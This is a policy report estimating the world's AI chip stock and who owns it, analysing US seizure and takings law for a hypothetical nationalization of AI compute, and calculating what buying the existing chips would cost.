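Growth has slowed since the rush after ChatGPT, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the latest year it grew 2.6-fold, a rate that doubles the stock about every nine months. If a government had made a perfect inventory in December 2025 and passed a law based on it the following June, the inventory would have missed about a third of the chips that existed by then.

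### Counting chips from revenue

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates their number from sales revenue. Nvidia makes most of the chips and publishes its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from each chip model, then divides by the model's estimated average price. For example, if Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter from a single model at $30,000 each, it sold a million chips. If each chip did 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, they would count as 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI checks its estimates against some shipment totals that Nvidia has disclosed for its two recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell.

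Epoch AI uses different methods for the other suppliers. It starts its TPU estimate from what Google pays Broadcom. Its Trainium estimate relies on one Amazon disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips the company had, the size of Amazon's known data centers, and some thin analyst coverage. For Huawei, the main Chinese maker, it uses outside analysts' numbers directly. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures.

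Most of the 90 percent intervals for individual chips and quarters extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Applying that range to the whole stock would give 21 to 46 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another, but a mistake about prices shared across chips would not cancel out.

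Stanford University's AI Index gives another total, 17.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The Index most likely used Epoch AI's data from a slightly earlier date, since it reports the same growth rate as Emberson, 3.3 times a year. Its total is therefore probably not independent evidence for a number somewhat below 20 million.

H100-equivalents also understate how much newer chips can do. Li's 2.6-fold growth figure covers only peak arithmetic. Over the same year, the stock's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running finished models on long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold. This second measure also counts memory and the speed of the links between chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news summary of Li's work. By that measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia Blackwell chip, does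 the work of eight H200s from the previous generation.

Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of the stock in mid-2026 by peak arithmetic, measured in H100-equivalents, and about 73 percent by inference capacity. A government that took only Blackwells could therefore get nearly three quarters of the capacity for running AI agents while taking only half of the H100-equivalents. However, the inference figure is a modeled estimate, and in a test with the Chinese AI model Kimi K3, the Blackwell-based GB300 reached only about half of its predicted throughput.

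### Who owns them

Nvidia's direct customers are often server assemblers, so a customer list wouldn't show who ends up owning the chips. But Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among the companies. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, equivalent to about 21 percent of data-center revenue.

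Epoch AI then compares the result with what each company spends on equipment and buildings. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center sales at about 11 percent in 2024. If the share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's spending on equipment and buildings, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to 13 percent. It also adjusts for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of the chips at 10 percent below the price everyone else pays, their dollars buy about 6 percent more chips than the average dollar.

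CoreWeave's chips are easier to estimate because the company reports its electrical capacity, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts CoreWeave's running chips as 781,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying the 850 megawatts by the number of H100-equivalents per megawatt at another large site gives 734,000, which is close to Epoch's count.

The table shows who owned AI chips at the end of 2025. The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the five companies' total minus Google's and Meta's holdings, and the last row is the remainder of 20 million.

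| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Share of Nvidia's data-center sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 9% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 6.9 million with Amazon and Oracle | 35% for the three | 21% |
| Amazon | (see Microsoft) | (see Microsoft) | 9% |
| Oracle | (see Microsoft) | (see Microsoft) | 7–8% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | |
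| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% | |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.16 million | 5–6% | |
| All others | about 3.2 million | about 16% | |

Google leads because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft is probably second, since it bought about a fifth of Nvidia's output. Amazon has its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and Oracle became a large buyer only around 2024. The total for all five companies is more certain than any one company's share because Nvidia's disclosures constrain it directly.

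The Chinese figure, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* takes from the New York Times, covers companies, not the Chinese state, and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Most seem to have gone through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If so, they are counted in the last row of the table and would make up between a tenth and half of that row's total.

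Dozens of smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, probably own most of the rest. In September 2025, Tesla reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents for training its driving software. Governments and universities own some of the remaining chips.

Epoch AI credits each cluster to the company that controls it, and warns that outside investors may own part of it. This is reasonable for data meant to show who has computing power, but a government making a compulsory purchase would have to buy from the legal owners. The five hyperscalers' 71 percent is a share of control. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for legal ownership, which would probably be lower.

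The list of owners is also changing. Anthropic owned almost none of the chips it used in 2025, but it has ordered TPUs of its own. Broadcom's apparent target for 2026 is a gigawatt of them, which Epoch AI calculates would be about 600,000 chips. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave or all the official Chinese buyers had at the end of 2025.

### What governments and universities own

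*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI machines built since 2019. Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in this dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities, which once built most of the leading machines, had fallen to less than 20 percent.

Even that is probably too high for the world as a whole. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of all AI computing power, and public laboratories are more likely than companies to announce their supercomputers. Private buyers also accounted for most of the growth in the stock during 2025. The hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

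The last row of the table, 16 percent of the total, covers governments and universities as well as neoclouds, Tesla and smuggled chips. Neoclouds probably own more than half of that row, which would leave the world's governments and universities with less than 8 percent of the total.

The US government owns a much smaller share. Its largest machine in Pilz and colleagues' data is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had 22 percent of the performance of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at that time, so El Capitan had about 44,000, or 0.2 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Five machines of that size would be about 1 percent. Classified computers could raise the federal share, but they would have to be very large to raise it much.

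El Capitan belongs to the Department of Energy, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work and uses the machine to simulate nuclear explosions. The Commission started in 1946 with practically all of the country's fissile material. If the Department were to nationalize AI chips, it would start with roughly 1 percent of them and have to acquire the rest from other owners.

Governments sponsor more computing than they own. Nvidia attributes 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build a country's own AI capacity. The buyers are mostly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Governments usually promote these projects, but companies own the hardware.

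### The claims on one cluster

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest AI sites in the world. It had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, about twice as many as six months earlier. Epoch AI believes that neither OpenAI nor the Stargate joint venture has an ownership stake in the site. OpenAI uses the campus and helped launch the joint venture, which gave the campus its name but seems to have become largely defunct by early 2026.

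Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware. Crusoe, a data-center developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm, own or co-own the site. Oracle told investors that it pays for equipment itself and leases land, buildings and power, with leases starting only when the landlord delivers a finished data center. Oracle rents out the chips to cloud customers, the largest of which is OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI mostly rents under contracts that keep the same chips in its fleet for several years.

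If the state bought these chips from Oracle, Oracle would still hold its lease on the building. To run the chips there, the state would need to take over that lease or get its own, because the chips depend on the building's power and cooling. The state could also move the chips, but it would have to dismantle a working cluster and find another site with enough electricity. Crusoe and Blue Owl would be left with a building designed for one kind of tenant, and OpenAI would lose the capacity it had planned its products around.

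Lenders may also have a claim on the chips. Oracle can borrow on the strength of its whole business or against its servers. A lender whose loan is secured by the servers may take the chips if the borrower stops paying, and would expect to be repaid before the owner received anything from a forced sale. If the state took a cluster worth $9 billion and its owner still owed $7 billion, the lender would get $7 billion of the purchase money and the owner would get $2 billion.

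Some clusters are owned by a special-purpose company, which the operator and outside investors set up mainly to hold the cluster. The company raises part of the money from investors and usually borrows the rest, with the chips as collateral. The operator then pays to use the chips over several years, and those payments cover the debt. Epoch AI says that some of SpaceXAI's data centers use this arrangement, as will Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building.

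SpaceXAI operates Colossus 2, near Memphis, and owns it jointly with outside investors. Anthropic has agreed to rent part of it. Epoch AI credits the whole site to SpaceXAI, but a government that bought it would have to value each investor's share, pay off any secured debt and decide what to do about Anthropic's contract. Anthropic may have the most to lose, and whether it could claim a share of the payment depends on whether its contract counts as property.

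Fissile material in 1946 had none of these layers. No bank had lent against it, and nobody had a contract to use it the following year.

### Five owners are easier to deal with than five thousand

A government could reach 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by dealing with five companies, and 78 percent by adding CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. All seven have their headquarters in the United States, publish audited accounts and know what equipment they have. The uranium prospectors whose property Congress mostly left alone in 1946 were far harder to keep track of.

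The sites are also difficult to hide, because one that draws hundreds of megawatts needs its own grid connection. More than 60 very large AI data centers, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, were operating or under construction in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. AI computing has moved somewhat closer to the case of Eldorado, where one company had everything the government wanted.

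This objection is serious, and it succeeds for some purposes. If the state wants a great deal of computing power, or control of the sites where companies train the largest models, five owners with large buildings are not much of an obstacle. The claim that AI chips are harder to nationalize therefore can't rest on the difficulty of finding them.

Concentrated ownership helps less if the goal is to control the whole stock, as in 1946. The 29 percent outside the five hyperscalers came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much as the entire world had a year earlier and more than three times what OpenAI was using. An owner outside the top five could still have a cluster as powerful as the best of 2024. Liang's total of 12 million for the largest sites includes unfinished buildings, and she estimates that it equals only about 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity.

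Concentration may also have peaked. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of data-center revenue slipped to slightly over half. Because a few very large buyers can demand discounts and design their own chips to replace Nvidia's, Nvidia invests in neoclouds to keep its customer base broad. But Google and Amazon already have their own chips, and the surge in TPU shipments in 2026 could push the hyperscalers' share of AI chips back up.

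Even when AI chips have few owners, many other companies have a stake in them. OpenAI and Anthropic were using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented, and many smaller companies rent from the same clouds. Lenders are likely to become more important too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on track to exceed their cash flow from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they have to draw on savings, borrow or bring in outside investors to keep buying at the same pace. Borrowing and outside investment give more people a claim on the chips or on the companies that own them.

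Having only a few owners could make a forced purchase harder in one respect. Five of the richest companies in the world would have the lawyers and the motive to contest the price, and each would know that the other four were in the same position. Thousands of small owners would struggle to organize, and most wouldn't find it worthwhile to sue over a few chips each.

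## The law of taking property that has a market price

If a hyperscaler went to court over a seizure of its chips, the judge would consider whether the government had the authority to take them before considering the price. An owner can ask a court to stop a seizure that no law authorizes, but if Congress has authorized it, the owner can normally only sue for money. In 1946 the Atomic Energy Act gave the government that authority, and the government owed almost no one compensation, so the courts had little to decide.

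### Truman and the steel mills

In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

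The Court found Truman's order unlawful even though it was much milder than nationalization. The companies kept title to the mills, and their presidents stayed on as operating managers for the government. Existing contracts stayed in force, the companies could go on paying dividends and bond interest, and the Secretary was to return each mill when he no longer needed it for national defense.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that no statute covered the seizure, but argued that the President's combined powers as chief executive and Commander in Chief implied a right to act. Black replied that seizing private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production was a decision for lawmakers, even in wartime. Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for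 public use", he wrote, and in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies.

According to Encyclopedia.com's article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Hugo Black and William O. Douglas insisted that the President needed specific authority from a statute or the Constitution, and three justices dissented because they thought the emergency justified Truman's seizure. Robert Jackson, in the concurrence that later courts have relied on most, wrote that the President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. That leaves some room for a seizure in an emergency that Congress has never considered, but the room looks small for AI chips because Congress once gave the President a general power to requisition property and then let it lapse.

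The companies won, but the government held the mills for almost eight weeks. A district judge ordered an end to the seizure on 30 April, but the court of appeals suspended his order the same day. A President who seized a data center without a statute might keep it for about as long, which is enough time to halt a training run or copy a model but not to run a national computing program.

### The seizure powers that remain

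Black mentioned two statutes that let the President take property, under conditions Truman hadn't met. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose procedure the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* describes Title II as authority to requisition materials, property and facilities for national defense. That wording would have covered AI chips. But Congress ended the title on 30 June 1953 through an amending act, according to testimony by Nicastro (2024), and testimony by Levin (2025) gives the same date.

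Many people still think of the Act as a law for nationalizing industry. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) traces this partly to the Act's broad Cold War wording and partly to publicity during the COVID-19 pandemic. The surviving titles let the government put its own orders first, allocate supplies, subsidize production and demand information, but not take ownership of property. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years and had done so 53 times by 2021, so a legislator who wanted to restore Title II would have regular opportunities. President Trump invoked the Act in October 2026 to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

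The other statute Black had in mind is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*. It lets the President order goods from anyone who operates a plant, mine or other facility capable of producing them, if Congress has authorized buying those goods exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions other agencies have since inherited. For an order above $25 million, or about 830 chips at $30,000 each, he must notify the Armed Services Committees and wait through 60 days of congressional session, during which either chamber may block it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't veto executive action alone, so the power to block an order this way is probably unenforceable.

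The operator must fill the order ahead of all others. If it refuses or fails to deliver, the President may take possession of the plant and run it, paying a fair rent. So the government could use this section to get new chips from a factory or server assembler in the United States, but it would be of little use for getting chips already installed. A data center sells computing time, which is neither an article nor a material. Even if a seizure succeeded, the government would gain possession but not title.

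Two other sections require less procedure but apply only in wartime. Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section (10 U.S.C. 4882), when war is under way or imminent, the government can order necessary products and seize a plant whose owner refuses to supply them, again paying rent. The U.S. Code's *Procurement of ships and material during war* section (50 U.S.C. 82) goes further and lets the government requisition whole factories and war material with just compensation. It dates from 1917, and its definition of war material centers on equipment for ships and airplanes. A government lawyer could try to apply either section to a data center, though neither was written for that purpose.

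The fifth power, the wartime vesting clause of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does transfer title. The 1977 law mainly lets the President block foreign transactions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints the clause. When the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, the President may confiscate the property of any foreign person, organization or country that he determines planned, authorized, aided or engaged in the hostilities. "All right, title, and interest" then passes to whatever agency he names. The 1946 Act used the same phrase. President George W. Bush used the power against Iraqi government property in a March 2003 order that the U.S. Code reproduces.

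The condition about hostilities is arguably met in 2026. The administration told Congress that hostilities with Iran began on 28 February, according to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*. In July, Trump announced that Iranian money under American control would pay for damage to ships and cargo, in a post quoted in Xinhua's *Trump says future maritime damages will be paid by U.S.-controlled Iranian assets* (2026). He cited no legal authority in the post.

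None of this would help the government take the hyperscalers' chips, because the hyperscalers are American. The clause would cover a Chinese company's servers in Virginia if the President determined that the company had aided Iran. He makes that determination himself, so the barrier may be lower than it looks.

| Power | What the government may take | Condition | Payment | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
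| Defense Production Act, Title II | Materials, property, facilities | Need for national defense | Just compensation | Lapsed in 1953 |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Possession of a plant or mine | Operator fails to fill a military order | Rent | In force |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | Possession of a plant | War or imminent war, and a refusal | Rent | In force |
| 50 U.S.C. 82 | Factories, ships, war material | War | Just compensation | Still in the Code |
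| Wartime vesting clause | Title to foreign property | Owner took part in or aided hostilities | None | In force |

A President might try to stretch the emergency powers law to cover American-owned chips. The Supreme Court recently read that law narrowly, ruling that the President can't use it to impose tariffs. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett argued in April that the law could still support tariffs connected with Iran because the country was "in a state of conflict", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump May Impose Iran Tariff Using Rejected Law, Aide Says* (2026). The legal commentary *War Tariffs* (2026) argues that the power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress alone and that "nothing about being at war changes that". Black made a similar argument about the steel mills.

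### What a new statute would have to say

The government's general condemnation law covers real estate, so the government would need a separate law to take the chips in a data center, even if it could condemn the building. Taking title is a larger step than licensing, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models would almost certainly need new legislation.

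Section 5(a)(2) of the 1946 Act is a good model for the central sentence of a chip law, which could likewise give the state title on the day of enactment and leave the chips running where they are.

Chips are harder to define in law than fissile material was in 1946, when Congress could define the property by its physics, as plutonium or enriched uranium. A chip law would need a threshold, such as a number of operations per second or a minimum cluster size, and chip designers could soon make it obsolete. Congress could let an agency add new chip models to the law, as the Atomic Energy Commission could add new materials. But each addition would take property from more owners, and the government would have to pay them.

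Claiming all chips "now or hereafter produced" would also cost more than claiming future plutonium did, because a chip company already owns the wafers, memory and circuit boards that go into a chip. If the finished chip became state property as soon as it was assembled, a court would probably treat that as a taking of the parts, and the company would have little reason to make more.

Congress would also have to deal with other parties' rights in the chips, a subject the 1946 clause never mentions. If the government took title subject to existing leases, it would be leasing chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it took title free of those leases, the two companies might have claims of their own.

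Finally, the law would need to give owners a way to claim payment. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes two trade-secret cases that suggest how to design one. In 1984 the Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent companies to arbitration over the value of their data before they could go to court. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, partly because companies had no way to claim compensation. An arbitration panel for chips would therefore make courts less likely to strike down the whole statute, and it would settle prices faster. The 1946 method, in which the Commission named a sum and paid half of it to anyone who objected, would be harder on an owner with loans to repay.

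### The market price and its exceptions

Suppose a cloud company bought 100,000 AI chips during a shortage for $4 billion, or $40,000 each, up from $30,000 before the shortage. It borrowed $2.8 billion against the chips and leased them to an AI developer for $1.2 billion a year, with three years left on the lease. Then Congress passes the new law and the state takes title to the chips. The numbers are invented, but lenders and customers have similar claims on real clusters.

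The main precedent on movable goods is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A 1930s program to keep raisin prices up let a committee require growers to hand over part of their crop to the government. In 2002–03 the share was 47 percent. Growers were entitled to whatever money remained after the government disposed of the raisins, which could be nothing. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand theirs over, and the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of about $200,000.

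In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. The government still had to pay for the raisins it took, even though the growers had a claim to any leftover proceeds from their sale. So the government couldn't avoid paying for a cloud company's cluster of AI chips by promising the company a share of whatever the chips later earned.

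The Court measured compensation by the goods' market value on the day the government took them. If 100,000 chips still sold for $40,000 each on that day, the government would owe $4 billion. If the shortage had eased and the price had fallen to $32,000, it would owe $3.2 billion, and the company would bear the $800 million loss.

The government had also argued that the Hornes benefited because the program raised the price of the raisins they kept. Five justices refused to deduct that benefit. Under that rule, if the state took half of a company's chips, it would owe the full price of that half, even though the remaining chips would become scarcer and probably more valuable.

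*United States v. Cors* (1949) is better for the government. In October 1942 the government requisitioned a steam tug and offered the owner $9,000. The Court of Claims valued the tug at $15,500 in a market where wartime demand had raised prices. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the government doesn't have to pay the part of a price created by its own urgent need, which the Court called "hold-up value".

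To apply *Cors* to the cluster, a court would have to decide how much of the $10,000 price rise government buying caused. If it caused half, compensation would fall to $35,000 a chip. Private companies account for nearly all the demand for today's chips, so the government's share of the rise, and therefore the reduction in compensation, would be much smaller.

Price controls could reduce the payment further. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a dealer. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound, the dealer wanted 22 cents, and the Court of Claims awarded 15. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the dealer was owed the ceiling price because it couldn't lawfully have sold the pepper for more at the time. The Court refused to add compensation for the chance to hold the pepper until controls ended,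 though an owner could still try to prove special hardship to get more.

If Congress had capped the price of the cluster's chips at $26,000 before it took them, these three rules would give the following results:

| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Total payment | Lender receives | Cloud company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price (*Horne*) | $40,000 | $4.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
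| Market price less half the rise (*Cors*) | $35,000 | $3.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Legal maximum (*Commodities Trading*) | $26,000 | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion | Nothing, and it still owes $0.2 billion |

The payment in the last row is 35 percent lower than in the first, and the cloud company's share falls to zero. Heavily indebted owners would therefore fight hardest over how the court measures the price.

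### The lender and the tenant

A lender's lien on the chips is property. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), after the Navy took title to unfinished boats and unpaid suppliers could no longer enforce their liens on them. The lender's claim would normally move from the chips to the compensation, but the lender would lose the remaining interest it expected to earn on the loan. If the compensation didn't cover the debt, as in the last row, the lender could pursue the borrower for the difference, unless the borrower was a special-purpose company with no other assets.

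The AI developer's claim depends on its contract. If it leases particular machines, it has a property interest, which courts value by comparing the agreed rent with the market rent. If similar chips now rent for $1.3 billion a year and the developer pays $1.2 billion, the lease is worth $100 million a year to it, or about $300 million over three years before discounting. Courts usually value the property as a whole and then divide the sum, so the developer's $300 million would come out of the $4 billion, and the cloud company would keep $900 million instead of $1.2 billion.

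If the developer has only a promise of computing capacity, it may get no compensation. *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) concerned a company with a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output, and the buyer lost a large profit. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had merely frustrated the contract, and so owed the buyer nothing. Many cloud contracts are more like Omnia's than like a lease because the provider can choose which machines to use. OpenAI, which mostly rents the same chips for several years, would have a better argument than a small company that buys computing by the hour.

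The developer may also have model weights, the numbers that training produces, stored in the building, and these may be worth more than its lease. Musser notes that trade secrets count as property under the 1984 pesticide decision, and that weights qualify for trade secret protection. If the state kept a copy of the weights along with the chips, it would probably owe compensation for them too, and a frontier model's weights have no market price. A sensible statute would give tenants time to move and erase their data before the state took the chips.

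### Taking the cluster for a year

The state might want the cluster only temporarily, to train its own model or get through a crisis. Two cases from the Second World War show that a temporary taking can cost more than one might expect.

*United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) arose after the Army took over part of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a long lease. The government wanted to pay a proportionate share of the long-term rent for empty space. The Court instead required the price that a temporary occupant would pay an existing tenant, and allowed the cost of moving out as evidence of that price. The government also had to pay for fixtures it destroyed or damaged.

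For the cluster, the government would owe what the developer could have charged someone to take its place at short notice, rather than the developer's $1.2 billion rent for the year. During a shortage, that price might be well above $1.2 billion. If its lease continued, the developer would collect this money, because it would still owe rent to the cloud company.

The government may also owe compensation for lost customers under *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took a laundry in Omaha in 1942 and kept it until 1946. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers, who went elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the company could claim the lost value of its customer routes as well as rent, because the Army had left it unable to continue or move its business.

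A small cloud company would have a similar claim if the state took its only site for three years. An AI developer that lost one of several clusters probably wouldn't, because it could look for capacity elsewhere and the state would not have taken over its business. But it's unclear how a court would treat a developer that looked for capacity and couldn't find any.

### Losses that usually go unpaid

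Under *General Motors*, when the government takes property permanently, the Constitution does not require it to pay for losses such as future profits, goodwill and moving expenses. The cloud company would therefore be paid for its chips but not for the business it had built around them. The developer's subscribers would have no claim against the government, since they own no part of the cluster.

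If the state removes the chips but leaves the building, it has taken nothing from a landlord who owns only the building. But the cloud company's lease may still be in force, as Oracle's lease in Abilene would be, and the company would then owe rent for an empty data center. It is doubtful that the company could recover that rent from the state, because courts have mostly worked out the rules on damage to remaining property in cases about land.

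Congress can provide more compensation than the Constitution requires. Since 1970, federal law has provided moving expenses for people and businesses displaced when the federal government acquires real estate, and a chip law could cover tenants' moving expenses too. That would address the strongest complaints about fairness but raise the cost.

### Why these disputes passed fissile material by

Courts decided the cases on tugs, pepper, laundries and warehouses between 1945 and 1950, the period in which Congress nationalized fissile material. The government argued before the Supreme Court over a few thousand dollars for a tug, but the whole stock of bomb material was transferred without a price because it had no outside owner, lender or tenant.

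The market rules would have been little help in valuing a gram of privately owned plutonium. The government was practically the only buyer, so a court that followed *Cors* and excluded the value created by the government's own demand would have excluded almost all of it. The court might have used the cost of production instead, but the owner would have struggled to prove that cost and the government would have refused to disclose it.

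### How much an emergency would lower the bill

An AI emergency serious enough to make Congress nationalize chips might also make judges reluctant to interfere. Musser points out that the government can also sometimes take property in response to an emergency without paying. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had blown up oil terminals in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to compensation. If officials disabled a cluster because a dangerous model was running on it, they could reasonably argue that the same rule applied.

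But that argument applies to property the government destroys. The Army in Manila paid for the fuel and vehicles it took for its own use. A government that wants working chips is acquiring property in the ordinary sense, and an emergency affects how much it must pay more than whether it must pay.

Congress can try to write the discount into the law. The requisition statute in *Cors* barred payment for any increase in value due to "the causes necessitating the taking". The U.S. Code similarly lets the government take over licensed power projects to make munitions, paying on the basis of "a reasonable profit in time of peace". The power companies accepted that formula when they took their licenses, but chip owners have accepted no such formula, and one imposed on them afterwards would have to meet the constitutional standard on its own.

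That standard would probably let a court exclude a price spike caused by the seizure itself, such as one from buyers rushing for chips when the bill reached Congress. It would be much less likely to let the court exclude the rise caused by OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers bidding against each other, because a market price normally includes the effect of such competition. A price ceiling could remove that rise too, but the Defense Production Act's title on price controls lapsed in April 1953, so Congress would need to legislate again. In the pepper case, the ceiling was part of a wartime system that applied to every seller. If Congress capped the price of chips a month before buying them, the owners would have a strong case that the cap existed only to reduce what the government had to pay them.

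## What buying the existing chips would cost

Buying every AI chip in the world in the fall of 2026 would cost roughly $500 billion if owners accepted an ordinary accounting value, and probably $550 billion to $650 billion at market prices. The servers, buildings and power equipment that the chips need would take the total past $1 trillion. Nobody has published such a figure, so the totals in this section are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's counts and prices and from Nvidia's revenue. Most of them could easily be wrong by a fifth or more.

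### The formula

Take the chips sold in each year, multiply their number by the average price buyers paid, and multiply again by the fraction of value they have left. Then add up the years:

cost = sum over years of (number sold × purchase price × fraction of value remaining)

The simplest rule for the last term is straight-line depreciation, in which a chip loses the same amount of value every year until it reaches zero. The fraction of value remaining is 1 minus the chip's age divided by its assumed life. For example, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each, or $23.3 billion in total. By the end of October 2026 they were about 1.2 years old on average. With a five-year life, they would have kept 76 percent of their value, or $17.6 billion.

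The quantities and prices come from a quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the prices are what the final customer pays for the chip, so they exclude most of the cost of the server and all of the cost of the building.

The table's Nvidia figures end in late October 2025, and more than half of all spending on AI chips came after that. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives a 21 percent rise from the previous quarter, which puts that quarter at about $89 billion. If revenue grew steadily in the two quarters before that, Nvidia's data-center sales over the whole year came to about $332 billion.

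About 82 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue comes from computing hardware, and the rest from networking equipment. Nvidia received about 78 percent of what the world spent on AI chips in 2025. If both shares held in 2026, that revenue implies buyers spent about $350 billion on AI chips from all makers in the year to October 2026.

| Year sold | Purchase price | Average age, end of October 2026 | Value left, 3-year life | Value left, 5-year life | Value left, 6-year life |
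|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 billion | 4.3 years | 0% | 14% | 28% |
| 2023 | $32 billion | 3.2 years | 0% | 36% | 47% |
| 2024 | $108 billion | 2.3 years | 23% | 54% | 62% |
| 2025 | $193 billion | 1.3 years | 57% | 74% | 78% |
| 2026, to October | $305 billion | 0.4 years | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| All | $648 billion | | $400 billion | $495 billion | $520 billion |

The three lifespans cover the range that Epoch AI considers likely for an AI chip. CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six years (Bizety, *GPU Depreciation*), and Amazon shortened its depreciation period from six years to five (Laurent 2026, *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*), so five years is a reasonable central case.

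Doubling the chips' assumed useful life from three years to six raises the total by only 30 percent, because buyers paid for almost half of the stock in 2026 and those chips have barely depreciated under any rule. Chips sold before 2025 make up only $71 billion of the central case.

### Checking the total

Nvidia's revenue can be used to check the older part of the table. The company reported $263.5 billion of revenue from computing hardware from February 2022 to October 2025. Multiplying the number of chips by the prices in Epoch AI's table gives $241 billion for the same period, about 9 percent less. The gap is partly because Nvidia's figure includes some server parts, software and cloud services. The table also uses a single price of $25,000 for every H100, although buyers probably paid closer to $31,000 in 2023, so the total above may be slightly low for the older chips.

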